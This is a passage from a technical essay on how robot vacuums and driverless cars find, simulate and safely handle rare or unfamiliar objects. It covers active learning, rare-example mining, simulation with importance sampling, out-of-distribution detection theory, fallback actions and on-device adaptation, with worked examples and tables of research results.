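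In *Teach and Grow*, Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) call the burden of this cycle a "retraining tax", since each gap requires new data, another training run and a check of everything the model could already do. Their robot arm avoids retraining by keeping its models fixed while an AI agent stores each new behaviour as a separate skill. The system succeeded in 92.4% of trials on LIBERO-Plus, the simulated test by Fei and colleagues. However, the agent has to reason between steps, which takes longer than running a trained network once.

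Companies have automated much of the loop. In 2021 Tesla's fleet ran 221 hand-written triggers, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI "critic" that flags poor driving in the company's recordings. Waymo then generates better responses to the same events, trains the system on them, and tests it in simulation before release. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo also uses reports from riders and local communities in the loop. Neither Waymo post measures how much the loop improves the driving.

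### Rare cases and hard cases

A fleet records far more than people can label. In *active learning*, the model helps to choose which images they label. Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection*, describe a system at NVIDIA that trains several detectors independently and looks for images on which they disagree. If detector e gives a probability $p_e$ that an object is present, and $\bar p$ is the average over E detectors, one of their scores is

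$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} H(p_e)$$

where H(p) is the entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and close to zero near 0% or 100%. If three detectors answer 95% and three answer 5%, the score is about 0.71. If all six answer 50%, the score is zero, because they agree that the image is ambiguous.

The researchers started with 100,000 labelled images and used this score to choose 200,000 more from a pool of about 750,000. The resulting detector scored 75.3 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 73.4 when they chose at random. Choosing the images with the lowest scores gave only 68.0. Active learning did require more labelling, because the images it chose contained 29% more objects than the random ones.

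Even a good measure of uncertainty can pick the wrong cases. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, distinguish rare objects, which the detector gets wrong because it has seen too few examples, from hard ones, which are ambiguous however many it has seen. A distant car that reflects only a few laser points is hard, and more examples of such cars would not help much. For a robot vacuum, a sock barely visible in the dark under a bed is hard in the same way.

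A team at Waymo used vehicles over seven metres long as a stand-in for rare objects. They trained a detector on a tenth of a labelled dataset, then added labels for about 3% of the remaining vehicles. The detector's errors were a poor guide to which data would help. Choosing vehicles it had got wrong gave a score of 34.1 on large vehicles, slightly worse than the 35.5 from choosing at random.

Their own method estimates how common each detected object's features are and sends the rarest objects to people for labelling, leaving out those that are far away or have few laser points. Large vehicles made up 32% of the objects it selected, compared with 2.6% of a random selection. With a strong automatic labeller handling everything else, the extra human labels raised the score on large vehicles from 43.6 to 57.1, a relative gain of 31%. A detector trained on human labels for the whole dataset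 scored 60.2. The rarest objects also included some wrongly labelled boxes, so a search for rare cases can turn up mistakes in the training data.

### Confident mistakes and private homes

If all six detectors give the same 1% probability of an obstacle where the ribbon lies, the disagreement score is zero. Jiang and colleagues' method would miss the ribbon too, because it scores only objects that the detector has found. People may therefore never see and correct the robot's most confident mistakes.

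The remedy is a signal that doesn't depend on the same model. Motional's *Technically Speaking Scenario Mining* describes how the driverless-car company checks its cars' detections against an offline labelling system's and trains on the objects the cars missed. This works only for objects that the offline system finds. Waymo builds its driver, simulator and critic on the same underlying model, so they could share blind spots. Waymo warns that without a discerning critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". Riders' reports are a more independent check.

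A vacuum has a few other signals that can reveal its camera model's mistakes, such as a jammed brush or a bumper that hits something the model labelled as floor. But a vacuum can smear pet waste across a carpet without jamming anything, so the maker may learn of it only when the owner complains.

Privacy limits the loop further, because a maker may see only the images that owners choose to contribute. Let N be the number of runs per day, p the probability of the situation, t the chance that it sets off a trigger and s the share of owners who send in their images. The expected number of useful examples per day is

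$$N\,p\,t\,s$$

If robots make a million runs a day, a rare case occurs in 1 in 100,000 runs, the trigger catches 10% of those cases and 2% of owners take part, the robots would collect one example every 50 days. Collecting a hundred would take almost 14 years. The owners who take part may also have different homes from those who don't.

### Where the next images should come from

A maker can also send out photographers, but it must then decide which conditions they should vary. Gao and colleagues collected the same amount of data for every factor in their fork experiments. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela and colleagues, 2025) first estimates how useful more data on each factor would be.

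They start with a small set of robot demonstrations, such as 30 for each of several factors, including lighting and camera position. To draw the curve for lighting, they remove every demonstration that varies the light and train a policy on the rest. They then put the removed demonstrations back in stages, training and testing a new policy each time. Four stages are often enough to fit a power law,

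$$S(n) = 1 - a\,(n + m)^{-b}$$

where S is the success rate, n the number of demonstrations that vary the light, m the number of all the others, and a and b are fitted constants. If the dataset has $n_0$ such demonstrations and the budget allows K more, the estimated gain per new demonstration is

$$\frac{S(n_0 + K) - S(n_0)}{K}$$

The researchers repeat this for the other factors, usually in pairs to save work, and by default spend the whole budget on the pair with the largest estimated gain.

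Suppose a vacuum maker has 1,000 images with varied light and 1,000 with varied floors, and a model trained on all of them has an error rate of 20% in unfamiliar homes. Training without the light images raises the error rate to 40%, while training without the floor images raises it to 22%. The fitted curves predict that 500 more light images would reduce the error rate to 16%, while 500 more floor images would reduce it only to 19.4%. The company should therefore collect more images with varied light.

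Zha and colleagues compared this strategy with others on five simulated tasks. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| How they spent the budget | 20 new demonstrations | 100 new demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| On the steepest curve | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| On the factor with the lowest success rate | 50.8 | 58.5 |
| Equally on all factors | 48.1 | 55.4 |

As with Jiang and colleagues' vehicles, adding data at the weakest point was not the best strategy. Following the steepest curve also worked best in tests with a real arm, which had to fold a towel, put a computer mouse in a drawer and move a toy tomato to a plate. It raised success by up to 26% over other strategies. Each real policy had only about 15 trials, so a single gap of that size could be luck, but the strategy came first on every real task.

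The advantage fades as data accumulate. On one task, the researchers doubled the starting set to 300 demonstrations and then added 20. Collecting those 20 where the curve was steepest gave 58.4% success, while dividing them equally gave 64.2%. Predictions also become less reliable as the number of added demonstrations grows, so a robot maker would do better to collect a modest batch and then redraw the curves.

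Testing dozens of policies on a robot takes a lot of work, so the team also tried a measure that doesn't require robot tests. They matched each image from the target setting to the training image with the most similar features, then averaged the similarities across all the matches. Curves based on this measure guided data collection almost as well as those based on robot tests.

### Random rooms and staged near misses

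A simulator can produce many conditions without a visit to anyone's home. In *domain randomisation*, it draws each image with random textures, lighting, shapes and camera positions, often without trying to make it look real. It also supplies the labels, because it places every object itself. If some simulated socks are striped and others are metallic or lime green, texture no longer predicts the label, so the network has to rely on shape, and a real sock is just one more variation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained a detector entirely on such images, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Artificial images also helped Xing and colleagues' robot arm, though less than real demonstrations did.

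Other simulators make dangerous moments more frequent. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained simulated drivers to make a risky move, such as cutting in, when it would reveal the most about the car under test. They trained these drivers only on safety-critical moments to avoid the curse of rarity. In one simulated highway test, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in normal traffic.

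That crash rate is obviously not the car's real one, so the researchers correct it by *importance sampling*. Let x stand for everything the surrounding cars do in one test, P(x) for its probability in normal traffic and q(x) for its probability in the simulator. Then

$$P(\text{crash}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}$ is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. If a manoeuvre is 20,000 times as common in the simulator as on the road, each crash it causes counts as 1/20,000 of a crash. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, used the same correction for cars that cut in, and reported a speed-up of about 10,000 over plain sampling.

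The table shows how many tests Feng and colleagues needed to estimate a crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Normal traffic | Staged traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
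| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the test tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. In all five rows, the gain is that engineers can measure a crash rate faster. Feng and colleagues did not use the staged near misses to train safer cars, leaving that for later work.

### Elephants, tornadoes and living rooms

Until recently, developers had to build simulated scenes by hand or reconstruct them from recordings. Newer simulators generate them with a *world model*, a network trained on video that produces what a camera would show next, given the vehicle's movements. Waymo (2026) presented a simulator based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind. Engineers can request a scene in words, change the weather in a recorded drive or convert dashcam video into what a Waymo car's cameras and lidar would record. Waymo's examples include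 a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a T-rex costume.

Waymo writes that simulated scenes prepare its cars for rare events long before the cars meet them on the road. But its announcement includes only demonstrations, with no measurement of how much the scenes improve real driving. One demonstration, published two months before a Waymo car failed to stop for a real flood, shows a flooded street. To teach a car to stop for a flood, engineers still have to run it through the generated scene, notice that its response is wrong and correct it.

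Developers have published little about how realistic their simulators are. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the company Waabi measured a "realism score" of 99.7% by comparing how its system drives in simulation and in reality. Other companies don't share similar measurements. Even a high score covers only situations that the company can also stage or record in reality, so it doesn't measure how realistically the simulator reproduces most tornadoes.

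A general-purpose world model could generate living rooms as well as streets, with a foil balloon in each. But its images might be least accurate from floor level, where a robot vacuum operates, because people seldom film from there. We can't tell how much such images help until a manufacturer trains a vacuum's perception model on them and tests it in real homes.

### What a simulator leaves out

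Importance sampling works only if the simulator gives some probability to every situation that could cause a crash. If q(x) is zero for one of them, no weight can correct for its absence. Feng and colleagues' simulator varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, two of the six layers engineers use to describe driving scenarios. The other four include temporary road changes and environmental conditions, so the construction closures and flooded road that caused problems for Waymo's cars would not have appeared in these tests. Liu and Feng add that many other methods can handle only short stretches of driving with few moving objects.

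World models cover much more, but someone still has to think of requesting a rare object such as an elephant. Without such a request, a world model tends to produce scenes that were common in its training videos. It can recombine familiar parts, as in Waymo's snow-covered tropical street, which is useful because nobody can record every combination. It is much less likely to produce an object unlike anything in the videos. Waymo accepts that simulations can "unconsciously smooth over" novel situations and says that no amount of simulation replaces driverless miles.

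In the first section's invented table, never-photographed kinds of object caused 40 of the 77 mistakes. Suppose a simulator can produce images of half of these kinds, and training on those images lowers the error rate for these objects from 80% to 20%. The 25 encounters with them then cause 5 mistakes instead of 20, and the total falls to 62. That is a large improvement without any new photographs, but the other half of the missing kinds still cause 20 mistakes.

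The total falls that far only if performance on ordinary objects doesn't suffer. Liu and Feng warn that overestimating the probability of dangerous behaviour makes a driverless car too cautious, and a vacuum can have the same problem. Suppose half of the dark shapes in its simulated training images are pet waste, compared with 1% of those in real homes. If the model gives a sock a 10% chance of being waste, the robot will use the wide margin, because 10% is far above the 1-in-200 threshold from the second section. The maker can correct this by multiplying the model's odds by the ratio of real to simulated odds:

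$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{1/99}{1/1} \approx \frac{1}{900}$$

That is below the threshold, so the robot can clean close to the sock. If the model gives a shape a 60% probability of being waste, the corrected probability is about 1.5%, and the robot still stays well away from it. The correction assumes that simulated waste looks like real waste and that the maker knows how common waste is in real homes.

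A robot maker could check how much of the tail its simulator covers by logging every new kind of failure in customers' homes and checking whether the simulator had produced something similar before the failure occurred. If it had done so for only two of the last 20, most of the new problems lie outside what the simulator generates, and running it longer with the same settings would do little to prevent them.

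## How a robot can act safely around objects it was not trained on

However carefully a maker collects and simulates images, its robots will still meet objects missing from the training data, but they can often avoid harm anyway. A robot vacuum that detects an object on the floor can steer around it without identifying it. If the vacuum detects a sign that its model may be wrong, it can take a *fallback*, a safe default action such as stopping or keeping clear.

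### Height above the floor

Lidar and structured light detect objects without learning from examples. A single moving camera can also measure height, because nearby objects shift in the image as the robot moves. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (Xue, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find obstacles on shiny floors, where a network can mistake a plant's reflection for a real plant.

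The robot takes two pictures at least 20 cm apart, and its wheel sensors measure how it moved in between. From this movement and the camera's height, software calculates where each edge in the second picture would have been in the first if it lay on the floor, then finds where it actually was. The difference, called *parallax*, is zero for anything level with the floor. Edges above the floor and reflections, which appear to lie below it, shift in opposite directions. A model made of decision trees combines the parallax with features such as colour contrast to score how likely each part of the image is to contain an obstacle.

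The team recorded 42 types of low obstacle in 15 indoor scenes and tested the method in scenes not used for training. The last three rows of the table are for ordinary networks that label every pixel of an image.

| Method | Obstacles found | False objects per image |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance and parallax | 77.5% | 1.87 |
| Appearance only | 64.5% | 1.86 |
| BiSeNet | 64.9% | 5.37 |
| FCN | 54.3% | 1.15 |
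| DeepLab v3+ | 52.0% | 2.48 |

Adding parallax removed more than a third of the misses and added almost no false detections. The scenes were new, but the same types of obstacle may have appeared in training, so the test is a better measure of how well the method works on new floors than with new objects.

The method still missed more than a fifth of the obstacles. Simulated motion blur reduced the share of obstacles found to 68.8% at the mildest level and 57.3% at the strongest, because the smallest obstacles disappeared in the blur. The software also took almost ten seconds to process each image. A robot moving at 20 cm per second would travel about two metres in that time. Xue and colleagues expect faster code to solve that problem.

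Depth cameras had trouble measuring these floors. A structured-light camera left large gaps in its measurements, and a stereo camera, which compares two views, gave completely wrong distances. A single laser beam worked from every angle, but a lidar that scans only at its own height misses low obstacles.

### Cables, puddles and ribbons

Parallax is weakest for flat things. If the robot moves a distance t towards a low edge of height z and ends up a distance d away from it, the parallax in pixels is roughly

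$$\frac{f\,t\,z}{d^2}$$

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the robot moves 20 cm, which leaves it a metre from the edge. A toy brick 3 cm high then has a parallax of 6 pixels. A cable 4 mm thick has 0.8 pixels, and a film of spilled water half a millimetre deep has 0.1, which is easily lost in the errors of tracking an edge between two pictures. At a distance of 30 cm the cable's parallax rises to about 9 pixels, but the robot then has only a second and a half to react.

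A stripe printed on a rug has no height either, so a robot can't distinguish it from a thin ribbon by geometry. To avoid flat hazards, the robot has to recognise them by appearance, which it learns to do from training data. The foil balloon combines both cases, because its body stands well above the floor but its ribbon lies flat. A vacuum that stays 15 cm away from the balloon could still drive over the end of a metre-long ribbon.

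### A score and a threshold

Software can also check whether an image resembles the training data. An *OOD detector* gives each image a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the probability of the classifier's top label, with an alarm when it is too low. Another is the distance between the image's features z and those of the training images,

$$S(z) = (z-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)$$

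where μ is the average of the training features and Σ measures how much they vary, separately and together. A deviation counts for more in a feature that hardly varied in training. If the engineers make the threshold stricter, the detector misses fewer unfamiliar objects but raises more false alarms.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither top probability nor feature distance measures unfamiliarity. A low top probability means the classifier is uncertain, which can also happen with a familiar object that is hard to see. A large distance means the features are unusual, but a ribbon on pale carpet may have almost the same features as bare carpet, because training never required the network to tell them apart. The paper also argues that larger models and more data do not fix this problem.

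But larger models make the errors rarer. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) built detectors for unfamiliar inputs from the features of pretrained networks, without using labels. In one test, the familiar and unfamiliar images came from two similar collections of small pictures. With features from a large DINOv3 network, the detector ranked a random unfamiliar picture as stranger than a random familiar one 94.3% of the time. As the networks grew, a simple distance score caught up with the team's more elaborate one.

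Results depend heavily on how closely the unfamiliar objects resemble familiar ones. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) collected 655 pictures that are labelled as one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes but belong to none of them. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, labelled "electric ray". The researchers set every threshold so that 5% of familiar pictures raised an alarm. Each row of the table covers eight models, and the first two rows use each model's best score.

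| What the detector uses | Unfamiliar pictures missed |
|---|---|
| A classifier trained on ImageNet | 64% to 80% |
| A CLIP-style model with the names of the 1,000 classes | 72% to 87% |
| The same, plus about 19,600 names of similar things, written by a language model | 51% to 73% |
| The same, plus the correct names of the unfamiliar things instead | 6% to 34% |

In the last two rows, the detector also compares each picture with the extra names and raises an alarm if those match too well. The detector in the last row isn't usable in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which objects will turn up. But its result shows that the models' features can separate most of these pictures, and that the main thing missing is a good list of names. A vacuum maker can extend such a list much more cheaply than a collection of photographs, but a person or a language model still has to think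 of objects to add, such as foil balloons.

These pictures are especially hard because they had already fooled people. On 14 older tests, the team's most accurate classifier, paired with the best scoring method for each test, missed between 1.2% and 48.2% of unfamiliar pictures.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar objects are rare. Suppose that one encounter in 1,000 involves an unfamiliar object, and that the detector catches 95% of these but also raises an alarm for 5% of familiar objects. In 100,000 encounters it raises 95 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is

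$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.9\%$$

If the detector caught only half of the unfamiliar objects, as with the hardest pictures, about 1% of its alarms would be correct. With the earlier detection rate and the first section's rate of one unfamiliar object in 200, about 9% would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct with that same detection rate and one unfamiliar object in 1,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

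The robot could wait for three alarms in a row. If the errors in successive images were independent, this would make 87% of alarms correct and still catch 86% of unfamiliar objects. But Sinha and colleagues point out that a robot's inputs are correlated over time. If an odd rug pattern triggers a false alarm in one image, it will probably do so in the next two.

### Learning from familiar images alone

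A detector has to learn to recognize unfamiliar objects from examples of familiar ones alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied when this is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, can perform as close as we like to the best available detector in every situation under consideration. They proved that no algorithm can do this if the situations are unrestricted.

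One obstacle is that some familiar and unfamiliar objects look alike to a robot's camera. Suppose that 2% of familiar objects and 30% of unfamiliar ones look like a dark string. If α is the share of encounters that involve unfamiliar objects, accepting every dark string as familiar causes errors in 30% × α of encounters, and rejecting every one causes errors in 2% × (1 − α). Rejecting is better only if α is above about 6%. A developer can estimate the 2% from the training images, but those images contain no information about the 30% or α, so collecting more of them cannot show which rule is better.

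Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, because unfamiliar inputs might lie in the gaps between training examples. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proved that this problem remains even if the algorithm gets as many examples as each situation requires, disproving a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

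Both papers also give conditions under which detection is learnable. One is a minimum distance τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Under this condition, a robot's detector can accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, because none is that close. With few training examples, it also rejects many familiar inputs, but these false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the gaps, even if the data never includes an unfamiliar object such as a balloon.

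Nobody can guarantee such a distance for a floor. If the network gives a ribbon the same features as carpet, the distance between them is zero. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than the general theory implies because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties such as this separation. A vacuum's detector may still work, but the theorems show that good results on one set of unfamiliar objects can't guarantee good results on all others. Fang and colleagues conclude that different settings need different algorithms.

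### What to do after an alarm

Sinha and colleagues note that a robot must always choose some action, even when a detector signals that the robot's model may be wrong. They therefore want engineers to judge unfamiliar inputs by how they affect the whole robot. A delivery drone will probably be fine if it fails to detect a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, but it may crash if it fails to detect a nearby tree.

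By this standard, many of a vacuum's mistakes about unfamiliar objects don't matter. If the vacuum labels a new kind of slipper as a shoe, it still drives around the slipper. The dangerous mistakes make it drive over something it should avoid, such as a ribbon labelled as floor. A maker should therefore measure how many of these dangerous mistakes a detector prevents, which may be quite different from the share of unfamiliar images it flags as unfamiliar.

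Fallbacks also have costs, which vary greatly between robots.

| Fallback | Robot vacuum | Car on a freeway |
|---|---|---|
| Keep clear | Leaves a dirty patch | May have to swerve into another lane |
| Slow down | Takes longer to clean | Risks being hit from behind |
| Stop | Leaves the job unfinished | Blocks a lane of fast traffic |
| Ask a person | Can wait for hours | Needs an answer within seconds |

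A robot vacuum can reasonably keep clear of an object after every alarm, even if only 1.9% of alarms are correct. This is worthwhile if hitting an unfamiliar object is, on average, more than about 54 times as bad as leaving one dirty strip. In the second section, touching pet waste was 200 times as bad. A vacuum that passes ten objects per run and keeps clear after every alarm would needlessly avoid a familiar object about once every two runs.

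The same detector would be useless for triggering emergency stops on a freeway. If a car passed one object per second, the detector would raise a false alarm about every 20 seconds. Its engineers would have to accept more missed objects to get fewer false alarms, or have the car stop only on the strongest evidence and slow gradually for weaker alarms. At 65 miles per hour the car covers 29 metres every second, so it would travel 290 metres if a remote operator took ten seconds to reply.

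Sinha and colleagues warn that engineers must also check that the fallback itself is safe. A drone that lands whenever its detector fails might land on a busy road. A fallback can also be too weak, as when Waymo's cars detected flood water and drove on slowly.

A more cautious vacuum would treat everything as an obstacle unless the model identifies it as clear floor or dirt. The robot then doesn't need a separate way to flag unfamiliar objects such as a balloon. But it will also avoid some dirt, as the Saros 20 avoided large debris in the RTINGS test. This design also doesn't help if the model confidently labels a ribbon as floor.

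A robot can sometimes reduce the need for fallbacks. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a drone avoid aggressive manoeuvres in conditions where it has little data. A vacuum could similarly drive more slowly in a room it hasn't cleaned before, which would also reduce motion blur.

### A large model as a teacher

An owner may be willing to identify one strange object, but not one on every run. *VLM-Vac* (Mirjalili, Krawez and colleagues, 2024) sends such questions to a large vision-language model instead. It uses a research robot derived from the Roomba and a small detector that labels objects "suck" or "avoid". When the detector's confidence is below 0.9, the system sends the image to GPT-4o, which names the object and the type of floor and chooses an action. Another model draws a box around the object, and the system stores the result. After each day of cleaning, the system trains the small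 detector on such examples.

If the detector trains only on the latest day's images, it forgets what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. VLM-Vac therefore replays old examples. It turns GPT-4o's descriptions into lists of numbers, groups similar descriptions and takes a random sample from every group, so rare items such as pet waste stay in the training data. Grouping by image features worked less well because it tended to sort pictures by the floor they showed and put rings, crumbs and pet waste into one group.

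The team took 2,500 images of 12 kinds of object on three floors and divided them among nine simulated days, so that each floor came up every third day. The table gives averages for the last six days. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Daily training data | F1 score | Energy for training |
|---|---|---|
| New images only | 0.239 | 26.1 kJ |
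| A balanced sample of old and new images | 0.913 | 39.3 kJ |
| All images so far | 0.930 | 83.6 kJ |

Replay performed nearly as well as full retraining with less than half the energy, and the system queried GPT-4o less often as the days went on. The test was easy in one respect, because the robot had been on every floor after three days. The drop in queries therefore shows that the system adapted to one home, and it would still need help with a new kind of object.

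The robot gets that help only when the small detector is uncertain. If the detector gives a ribbon a 95% probability of "suck", the system doesn't send the image to GPT-4o. Mirjalili and colleagues suggest adding an OOD detector to catch such confident mistakes, although it would have the limitations described above. GPT-4o can also be wrong. If it labels the ribbon "suck", the small detector learns the wrong label and becomes confident in it, so the system stops sending similar images to GPT-4o. Each query also sends a picture of someone's home to an outside company, so some owners may switch the feature off.

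Learning on site can help a robot cope with new lighting as well as new objects. *World Robot Challenge 2020* (Matsushima, Noguchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a tidying robot recognised objects less well at a 2021 competition than in the laboratory because the lighting was different. The team collected data during the four preliminary rounds and trained the classifier further, and the robot did better in the semi-final than in any of those rounds. One semi-final is little evidence, but the new data had the advantage of coming from the rooms where the robot had to work.

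### Adapting without a teacher

Some methods adapt a model during use without any correct labels, an approach called *test-time adaptation*. They usually adjust only the layers that rescale the network's features, and they aim to make its predictions more certain. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class c, the software tries to reduce the entropy

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Test-time adaptation can improve accuracy greatly. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on heavily distorted ImageNet pictures. One model classified 29.9% of them correctly without adaptation and 60.6% with DeYO, an existing method, adapting to one picture at a time. The paper's own method keeps several adapted versions of the model, pushes them to differ and combines their predictions. This raised accuracy to as much as 63.4%.

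But a model with low entropy is certain, and it can still be wrong. When Shamsi and colleagues repeated the DeYO adaptation five times on pictures with zoom blur, all five runs reached almost the same entropy, between 0.241 and 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. A robot without labels could not use entropy to tell the best run from the worst.

Adaptation can also ruin a model that was working moderately well. In another test, the mix of classes changed over time, so some classes were much more common than others. A second model classified 33.6% of foggy pictures correctly before adaptation, but only about 1% after adaptation with either DeYO or an older method, Tent. Three ways of combining several versions of the model did little better, at 1% to 4%.

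A vacuum's camera has an even more lopsided mix, since most of its pictures show bare floor. A model that labels everything "floor" with complete certainty has an entropy of zero, which is the best possible score under the adaptation method. Suppose the model gives a ribbon a 60% probability of being floor and a 40% probability of being a cable. The quickest way to reduce the entropy is to raise the probability of "floor", which makes the model more confident in its mistake. Once that probability passes 90%, a system like VLM-Vac would also stop asking for help.

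A maker can limit this risk by testing every adapted model on a fixed set of labelled images before the robot uses it, and by restoring the old version if the new one fails. The maker would catch a model that had started to label pet waste as floor, but would miss a new mistake about ribbons unless the set included images of ribbons. Without those images, the maker would need a signal from outside the camera model, such as a jammed brush, to catch the mistake.
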